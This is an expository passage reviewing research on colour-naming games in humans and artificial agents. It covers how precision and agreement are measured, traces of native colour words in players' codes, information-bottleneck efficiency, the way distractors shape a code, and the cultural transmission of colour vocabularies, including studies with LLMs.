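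Comparisons between partners who chose each other lack this protection, however many rounds they include. Laboratory experiments are better for those questions, even with only 26 pairs.

### Precision and agreement

Two players can each give a symbol a precise meaning and still misunderstand each other, for example if one always uses the butterfly for purple and the other always uses it for orange.

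Morin, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Cultural Evolution of Precise and Agreed-Upon Semantic Conventions*, used the app's data to measure precision and agreement separately. For precision, they took the last 20 rounds in which a speaker had used a symbol and calculated how widely the targets were spread:

spread = (H / 5) × (log₂ w / 5)

H is the entropy of the targets in bits, which is low when the speaker nearly always uses the symbol for the same colour. w is the number of colours in the shortest arc of the circle that covers all these targets. Dividing by 5, the entropy of 32 equally likely colours, keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a speaker uses a symbol equally often for four neighbouring colours, H is 2, w is 4 and the spread is 0.16. If the four colours are instead evenly spaced around the circle, w is 25 and the spread is 0.37.

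Morin and colleagues expected precise uses of symbols to prevail because players would copy them from each other. Instead, the symbols speakers used most often had broader meanings. Speakers still became more precise as they played, evidently by narrowing their own uses rather than copying the most precise ones around them. This trend appeared in 62 of 64 alternative versions of the analysis, but it was small, with the estimated spread falling by only about 0.05 between a player's first thousand rounds and their ninth thousand. It also came from a follow-up analysis that the researchers ran after their main prediction had failed.

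Broad symbols may survive because players can combine them. If one symbol covers blue to purple and another covers purple to red, players can use both to pick out purple, which neither symbol does alone.

Morin and colleagues measured agreement in 156 pairs by comparing the colours for which the two players used the same symbol. Players did not clearly agree more about common symbols than about rare ones. On average, they agreed more about symbols that both used precisely, for a narrow range of colours, but the worst disagreements also involved precise symbols. Two narrow meanings may not overlap at all, which rarely happens with two broad ones.

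### Traces of English, German and French

A player who can't type "blue" may still think "blue" and look for a symbol that stands for it. The app's code would then partly be a translation of the players' own languages. To look for signs of this, Müller, Winters and colleagues (2021), in *Colour terms*, asked 50 native speakers each of English, German and French to apply basic colour words to the game's 32 colours. The English and French lists had seven words, and the German list had an eighth, "türkis" (turquoise). The researchers then checked whether colours that share a word in a language also tended to share symbols among players who spoke it.

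The fit was moderate to good in all three languages, and much worse when the researchers rotated each language's categories halfway round the circle. That test is easy to pass, because it puts the categories on nearly opposite colours. Rotating them by two or three colours would better show whether the exact borders matter.

The colour words also seemed to affect how English-speaking pairs played. These pairs succeeded more often when the four colours fell into more English categories. They also used more symbols when a distractor had the same English name as the target, much as speakers add "dark" to "blue" to distinguish between two blues. Neither effect appeared in German or French. The German pairs played almost three times as many rounds as the English ones, but every set contained colours from at least three German categories, so there was little variation. The French survey did not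 produce a clear category for red at first, and there were far fewer French rounds. Because the effects appeared in only one of three languages, they need to be replicated.

Pairs with one English and one German speaker did no worse than pairs who shared a language, even on the blue-green colours that only German speakers could call "türkis". So if players began with their own languages' categories, the differences were small enough for them to overcome. Or the words may not have shaped the code at all, and languages and symbol codes may both follow the way people see colours. Müller and colleagues make no causal claim. The three languages they studied were too similar to separate these explanations, so they suggest comparing languages that divide up colours very differently.

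### Colour chips as signals

Murthy and colleagues surveyed people's colour associations before running their reversed game, in which players send colour chips to identify words. They analysed answers from 485 people, each of whom saw 40 of the 200 words and chose a chip twice for each. Half of the 200 words were concrete and half abstract.

The choices for "lemon" varied about as much as if everyone had picked at random from 3 or 4 of the 88 chips, compared with around 64 for "responsibility". People were also less consistent in their own choices for the words they disagreed about with others. The average difference between one person's two choices for a word was smaller than the average difference between people, but the two correlated at 0.81 across words. So people seem to have a range of possible colours in mind for a word like "fairness", with some personal leaning, rather than one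 fixed colour.

People also know which words others are likely to disagree on. When they chose colours for the second time, they rated how strongly they expected others to make the same choice, and these ratings correlated at 0.88 with actual agreement. Some RSA models assume this kind of uncertainty about a partner's meanings. The correlation is across words, so it doesn't show that someone who chooses an unusual colour for "lemon" knows that it is unusual.

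In the game, 107 pairs each played with two sets of four words, one with widely shared colour associations and one without. Every word was the target six times. The players swapped roles after each pass through the eight words, and both learned after every round whether the listener was right.

| Words | Correct on first pass | Correct on sixth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared associations | 67% | 91% |
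| Varied associations | 54% | 78% |

Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points for both kinds of word, so six passes of adapting to a partner did not close the gap between them. But even on the first pass, before they could agree on anything, pairs were right about the harder words more than twice as often as they would have been by guessing.

Each player also chose chips alone before and after the game, for the words they played with and for eight others. Partners' choices moved closer together for the words in the game and stayed about as far apart for the rest, so general practice can't explain the change. The player who spoke first moved less. By the end, the second speaker was choosing colours closer to their partner's original choices than to their own. The colour a pair adopts for "fairness" therefore depends partly on who happens to go first, as one would expect of a convention.

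These pairs had an easier task than the pairs in the symbol experiments, because they got feedback and saw the same words repeatedly. A listener only had to remember that dark green had meant "obligation" last time. The game shows how fast people adapt with feedback and repetition, while the symbol experiments show that pairs can improve without either.

### Does a shared view help a code form?

Seeing the same colours could help a pair build a code, because the listener has a better chance of working out what a new symbol means. But it could also hinder them, because they can succeed with a vague symbol and so have less reason to make it precise. Müller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Winters, Kirby and Smith, in which players learned an invented language and then used it with each other. Pairs who shared a view ended up with languages that were harder to interpret without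 that view.

Winters and Morin (2019), in *From Context to Code*, compared four ways of passing on information with graphic signals:

| | Used at once | Used later |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Stable, accurate codes | No such codes |
| One person, alone | No code needed | Accurate, but less stable codes |

Only live exchange between two people consistently produced stable and accurate codes. People who wrote notes for themselves understood them later, although the notes were less systematic. A code is a set of reliable links between signals and meanings. In a short conference version, Winters and Morin explain that people can communicate efficiently even with a weak code if the context supplies the missing information.

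Their live pairs shared a view of the situation and got immediate feedback, while those who left messages for later had neither. Müller and colleagues varied only the view. All their listeners could ask for clarification, and pairs improved at about the same rate whether or not the speaker saw the distractors. Together, the experiments suggest that building a code depends more on partners being able to respond to each other than on sharing a view, which mainly helps individual messages succeed. This is still a guess, because nobody in these experiments shared a view without also being able to respond.

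Removing the context at the end of the game would directly test whether a shared view produces better codes or only makes vague ones workable. After playing with four colours at a time, each listener could see the partner's symbols one by one and point to their meanings on the full circle of 32 colours. Listeners who had shared a view with their partner should point closer to the right colour than other listeners if their codes are better, but should lose their advantage if the codes are only vague.

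### Telling a convention from a lucky guess

With four colours, a listener who guesses has less than one chance in a thousand of being right five times in a row, so repetition soon rules out luck. It is harder to rule out a shared association. If a speaker sends a sun for yellow, the listener may understand it the first time and every time after that, without the pair having agreed on anything. The available tests separate the three explanations to different degrees:

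| Test | Lucky guess | Shared association | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker later uses the signal for the same colour | Only by chance | Yes | Yes |
| Both players, asked separately, give the same meaning | Only by chance | Yes | Yes |
| The signal still works with new distractors | Only by chance | Yes | Yes, unless it depended on the old ones |
| A new partner understands it | Only by chance | Yes | Less often than the old partner |

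Testing a pair's descriptions on a new partner is the only way to tell a convention from an association that everybody shares. The result is usually a matter of degree. In the games with abstract shapes, for example, outsiders understood well over half of the descriptions. Boyce and colleagues found that outsiders had the most trouble with descriptions unlike those of other players, which suggests that a pair's code becomes more private the further it moves from what most people would say.

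A new partner may also do badly for lack of practice, so the best test would swap listeners between two experienced pairs. Suppose pairs get 80% right with their usual partners, 65% after the swap, and 45% when they first start. The 15 points lost in the swap would measure the private part of their codes, and the 20 points kept would come from general skill or from conventions that both pairs had reached independently. Neither Müller and colleagues in the laboratory nor Murthy and colleagues did this. In the app, players changed partners all the time, but they chose when to switch and whom to play with next.

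## How artificial agents develop colour vocabularies

Players who aren't allowed to use words in a colour game can still draw on their native language and colour associations, so it is hard to tell how much of their code they invented. Neural networks with random starting weights have neither, so researchers can train them to play together and test whether the game alone can produce something like a human colour vocabulary.

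According to Zhang and colleagues, the artificial agents in Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme's 2005 paper, "Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language", developed colour categories from scratch through repeated language games. Later studies added simple constraints from human perception and produced more human-like vocabularies. Recent work with neural networks mainly concerns how efficient the vocabularies are, which the early simulations did not address.

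### The training loop

The speaker network receives the target's CIELAB coordinates and assigns a probability to each symbol on a fixed list. The program draws one symbol and passes it to the listener network, which picks a colour. If the pick earns a reward, training makes the speaker more likely to send that symbol for the target colour, and the listener more likely to make the same pick when it receives that symbol.

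The symbols mean nothing at first. Suppose that, by chance, the speaker sends symbol 17 for a green and the listener picks that green. This success makes both responses slightly more likely, so the next success with symbol 17 depends a little less on chance. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar colour coordinates, so the speaker also becomes more likely to use symbol 17 for neighbouring greens.

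In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) used a game without distractors. The listener receives only the symbol and has to find the target in a palette of 330 colours. Exact hits are rare, so the reward depends on how close the guess is. It equals exp(−0.001 d²), where d is the straight-line CIELAB distance. A guess 10 units from the target gets a reward of 0.90, and one 50 units away gets 0.08.

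In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), the speaker saw only the target, and the listener chose between the target and one distractor. In other games, the speaker sees the whole context.

These differences affect what a good vocabulary has to do. The speaker needs to convey the target colour as closely as possible when there are no distractors, but otherwise only needs to convey enough for the listener to rule them out. A speaker that can see the distractors can use different words for the same target in different rounds, as people do, while one that can't see them needs words that work on average, whatever distractors turn up.

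### The information-bottleneck measure

To compare these codes with human vocabularies, most researchers use the scale that Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) applied to the World Color Survey in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. For that survey, speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colours.

The measure assumes that the speaker's impression of the target is slightly blurred, so the speaker's meaning, M, is a probability distribution centred on the target in CIELAB and spread over nearby colours. The speaker turns this meaning into a word, W, and the listener reconstructs a distribution by averaging the distributions for all the colours W might stand for.

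The complexity of the vocabulary is I(M; W), the number of bits that the word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy is I(W; Y), the number of bits that the word carries about Y, the particular colour the speaker has in mind. An efficient vocabulary makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(M; W) − β × I(W; Y)

A higher β gives accuracy more weight. (The rate–distortion analysis of RSA uses related mathematics, but for reasoning within a round.)

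For example, suppose there are two reds and two blues, all equally common, and the speaker's probability distribution puts 80% on the target and 20% on the other colour of the same hue. Before hearing anything, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about the colour.

If one word covers both reds and the other both blues, hearing "red" leaves the listener evenly split between two colours. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, down from 2, so the word supplied 1 bit. If each word instead covers one red and one blue, the listener assigns the four colours probabilities of 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. This leaves 1.72 bits of uncertainty, so the word supplied only 0.28.

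| Code | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| Each word covers one red and one blue | 1 | 0.28 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.28 |

The red/blue and mixed codes each have two words and are equally complex, but the red/blue code is far more accurate because it groups similar colours. Going from two words to four doubles the complexity but adds only 0.28 bits of accuracy, because the speaker's own impression of each red is blurred. Of the four codes, the red/blue one scores best when β is between 1 and 3.6, the four-word one scores best above that, and the mixed one is not the best at any β.

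For real colours, a computer can find the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that all 110 languages and English came close to this limit. Their colour vocabularies differ a lot in complexity, but adjusting β alone produced artificial vocabularies similar to each one. An otherwise comparable model that measured complexity by counting colour terms fitted the languages much worse.

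### What the networks come up with

Kågebäck and colleagues trained 250 pairs of networks with different amounts of noise in the colours the speaker received. More noise led to smaller vocabularies. For a given number of words, the networks communicated about as efficiently as human languages do.

But the networks' colour categories were not especially similar to human ones. The researchers measured similarity with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance overlap. Among vocabularies with six terms, two human languages scored 0.53 on average, while a human language and a pair of networks scored 0.28. An algorithm that grouped nearby CIELAB colours, without any communication, scored 0.40 against the human languages. It was also closer to the human languages than the networks were at every other vocabulary size.

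One visible difference was that networks with few words failed to separate light greys from dark ones. Kågebäck and colleagues suggest the noise may be the cause, because they added the same amount to every dimension and the palette varies least in lightness.

Chaabouni and colleagues gave their speaker 1,024 symbols, more than enough to name every colour separately, but the networks used far fewer. Their vocabularies lay close to the efficiency limit and had complexities of 0.84 to 2.8 bits, much like human languages. For comparison, a vocabulary of six equally common words with sharp borders has a complexity of 2.6 bits.

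The researchers traced this simplicity to the discrete symbols. During training, they varied how much the speaker could blend several symbols in a message instead of sending a single one. More blending produced more complex vocabularies, and the most blending also made them less efficient. A larger speaker network did not make the vocabularies more complex, and with discrete messages it made them simpler.

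This comparison includes only pairs that reached at least 95% success, and discrete training failed more often. This selection probably doesn't explain the result, since a success threshold should mostly remove vocabularies that are too simple. However, the conclusion that the game produces an efficient code applies only to the successful pairs.

### How the distractors shape the code

In the toy case, suppose the speaker can't see the distractor and the listener guesses when the word fits both colours. These are the success rates of the two codes with two words:

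| Distractor | Reds share a word, blues share a word | Each word covers one red and one blue |
|---|---|---|
| Always the other colour of the same hue | 50% | 100% |
| Any of the other three | 83% | 83% |
| Always a colour of the other hue | 100% | 75% |

Which colour vocabulary works best for a pair of agents depends on how the experimenter picks the distractors. When the distractors are very different from the target colour, it works best to give similar colours the same name, as people do. When they are close to the target, it works better to use one name for colours as different as a red and a blue, because the listener never has to tell them apart. The pair can then win every round with a vocabulary that would make no sense to a person. Random distractors favour neither vocabulary.

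With more words available, near distractors should instead encourage finer distinctions. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by setting a minimum distance between target and distractor, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of all distances in the palette. They also used a clustering algorithm to look for the simplest vocabulary that would win every round:

| Minimum distance | Success of best network pair | Its complexity (bits) | Complexity of simplest perfect code found |
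|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 95.5% | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| 50th percentile | 98.8% | 2.68 | 3.75 |
| 80th percentile | 98.8% | 2.24 | 3.12 |

Perfect play requires a much more complex vocabulary when distractors can be close to the target colour. The networks' vocabularies became only gradually more complex as the minimum distance between colours fell, and no two settings differed significantly. The networks mostly kept a simple vocabulary and lost a few rounds as a result.

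*NeLLCom-Lex* varied the distractors for agents that had first learned human colour names. Speakers that played only far rounds used "pink" for a much broader range of colours than those that played only close rounds. Agents trained on close rounds also did best in close rounds. But the training rounds hardly affected how many words the agents used overall or how specific those words were on average. Playing far rounds did not leave the agents with a coarse vocabulary, perhaps because they had started with the finer one that people use.

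### When the speaker sees the context

In another *NeLLCom-Lex* experiment, some speakers never saw the distractors, either while learning human colour names or while playing. Their words were very specific, averaging 5.28 on a scale where higher means more specific, compared with 2.60 for speakers that always saw the distractors and 2.78 for people. They also used fewer different words (about 21, compared with about 35) and succeeded less often. Without the distractors, a speaker can't tell which rounds are hard, so it can't reserve its specific words for them.

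Carlsson and Dubhashi (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games*, added pragmatic reasoning. Their agents saw five colours per round in training and took turns as speaker and listener. Some used ordinary RSA, in which the speaker gets credit only for the probability that the listener picks the target. Others used a version that gives partial credit for near misses:

S(w | m) ∝ (Σ Z(m, m′) × L(m′ | w))^α

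Here m is the target, L(m′ | w) is the probability that the listener picks colour m′ on hearing word w, and Z is the similarity of m and m′, from 0 to 1. Suppose one word leaves the listener equally likely to pick the target or a colour with a similarity of 0.9 to it, and another leaves the listener equally likely to pick the target or a completely different colour, with a similarity of 0. Ordinary RSA rates the words equally. The new version scores them 0.95 and 0.5, and with α at 5, as in the paper, the speaker is about 25 times as likely to choose the first word as the second.

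The agents that gave partial credit developed the most efficient vocabularies, followed by agents trained with rewards but no explicit reasoning, and then ordinary RSA agents. As the reasoning got deeper, the words' underlying meanings became more ambiguous, yet agents using the new version communicated more accurately. They could use reasoning to make a vague word precise enough, so they had less need to learn precise meanings.

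The ranking may depend on the context. Carlsson and Dubhashi measured efficiency with the whole palette as the context, where an exact hit is nearly impossible and near misses count for a lot. That favours an agent designed to value near misses. Ordinary RSA might do better in a game with three patches, where the listener is either right or wrong.

A fixed pair can also develop a code that nobody else would understand. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) therefore trained whole populations of agents. Some of the training used the three-colour contexts from the Stanford recordings, without the human words. Every agent both speaks and listens, and its partners change. The speaker tends to choose symbols that fit the target better than they fit the distractors. The listener learns to find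 the target. It also learns to send the symbol it has just received if it is the speaker in a similar round.

They measure convention directly, as the probability that two agents would use the same symbol in the same round. Across their experiments, which also used photographs, languages with more agreement were easier to learn, which would help a convention survive as new agents join.

### Passing a vocabulary on

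A colour vocabulary can be efficient without resembling a human one. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by placing between three and ten category centres at random in the palette. These tended to be more efficient than the human languages, but 38% did not closely resemble any language in the survey.

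What moved vocabularies towards human ones in their simulations was a combination of communication and teaching. Each generation consists of a new speaker and a new listener:

1. The speaker learns from 300 examples of colours named by the previous speaker, and the listener learns from the new speaker.
2. The two play the game without distractors, and both adjust to the rewards.
3. The speaker names a new sample of colours for the next generation.

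With teaching but no play, vocabularies became too simple, and about 6% collapsed to a single word. With play but no teaching, many became more complex than any language in the survey. With both, the vocabularies stayed within the human range, even when 100 words were available. When Carlsson and colleagues started the process from the 302 efficient but unfamiliar vocabularies, the average distance to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 means identical.

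Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, got human-like vocabularies without passing the language through generations of agents. They added the two sides of the information bottleneck, informativeness and complexity, to the reward for winning. On a similar scale, the average distance from a human language to the nearest artificial one was 0.15, compared with about 0.4 for agents rewarded only for winning. This shows that the added pressures are enough to produce human-like vocabularies, but not that these pressures arise by themselves, as they seem to when agents teach each other. The method also produces vocabularies at every level of complexity, which makes it easier to find a close match for each human language.

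Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tried the teaching half of this process with two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*. Each chain began with made-up words assigned to colours at random. In each generation, the model read a small sample of colours with their made-up names and then named all 330 colours. A sample of its answers went into the prompt for the next generation.

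Both models' vocabularies became more efficient and more like human ones over the generations. Gemini's covered the full range of complexity found in human vocabularies, while Llama's stayed at the simple end.

The task had no listener, no distractor and no reward for being understood, so it tests learning and transmission, not communication in context. Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories and are not simply imitating their training data. The made-up words stop a model from copying English names directly, but a model trained on many texts about red things may still group reds together under any name, so the bias could come from human language. Running the chains on stimuli that no language has words for would help to show whether it does.

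Nobody seems to have published a version with a listener, or one with this year's models. A recent review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), also places language models' colour terms near the efficiency limit. It adds that the models' internal representations lose fine distinctions that people keep, which might matter little in a naming task but a lot in a close round, where the colours are similar.

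### Codes that win without naming colours as people do

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, agents became more successful at the game while the colours each word covered became more scattered. To measure this scatter, the researchers drew the smallest region without dents or holes around each word's colours and calculated what fraction of it the word covered. The average fell from 0.60 before the agents played together to 0.24 afterwards. Training a speaker with 30 listeners instead of one raised it to 0.31, close to the human value of 0.32, but this speaker used only about 22 words, compared with 49 for people.

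Each of the usual checks has a gap of this kind:

| Check | A code that can pass without being human-like |
|---|---|
| Success in the game | One in which a red and a blue share a word, if distractors are always near the target |
| Compact categories | One word for everything, or equal slices of the hue circle that ignore lightness |
| Efficiency | Many of the 800 random vocabularies |
| Similarity to human languages | One learned from human names, which is human-like only because it started that way |

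Similarity scores also need a human baseline, because human languages differ from one another too.

None of these checks is designed to catch a code that names no colours. If both players see one target and one distractor, two symbols meaning "the lighter one" and "the darker one" will win every round in which the colours differ in lightness. Even a listener that scores each patch separately can follow this code by picking the patch that scores higher for "dark". On a map of the palette, such a symbol would appear among reds, greens and blues, which might partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found such scattered categories.

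An experimenter can test whether a symbol names a colour or means something relative, such as "darker", by keeping the target and changing the distractors. An agent should mostly keep using a colour name, though it may switch to a more specific one when a distractor is close in colour to the target. It will stop using a symbol for "darker" when the other patch is darker than the target.
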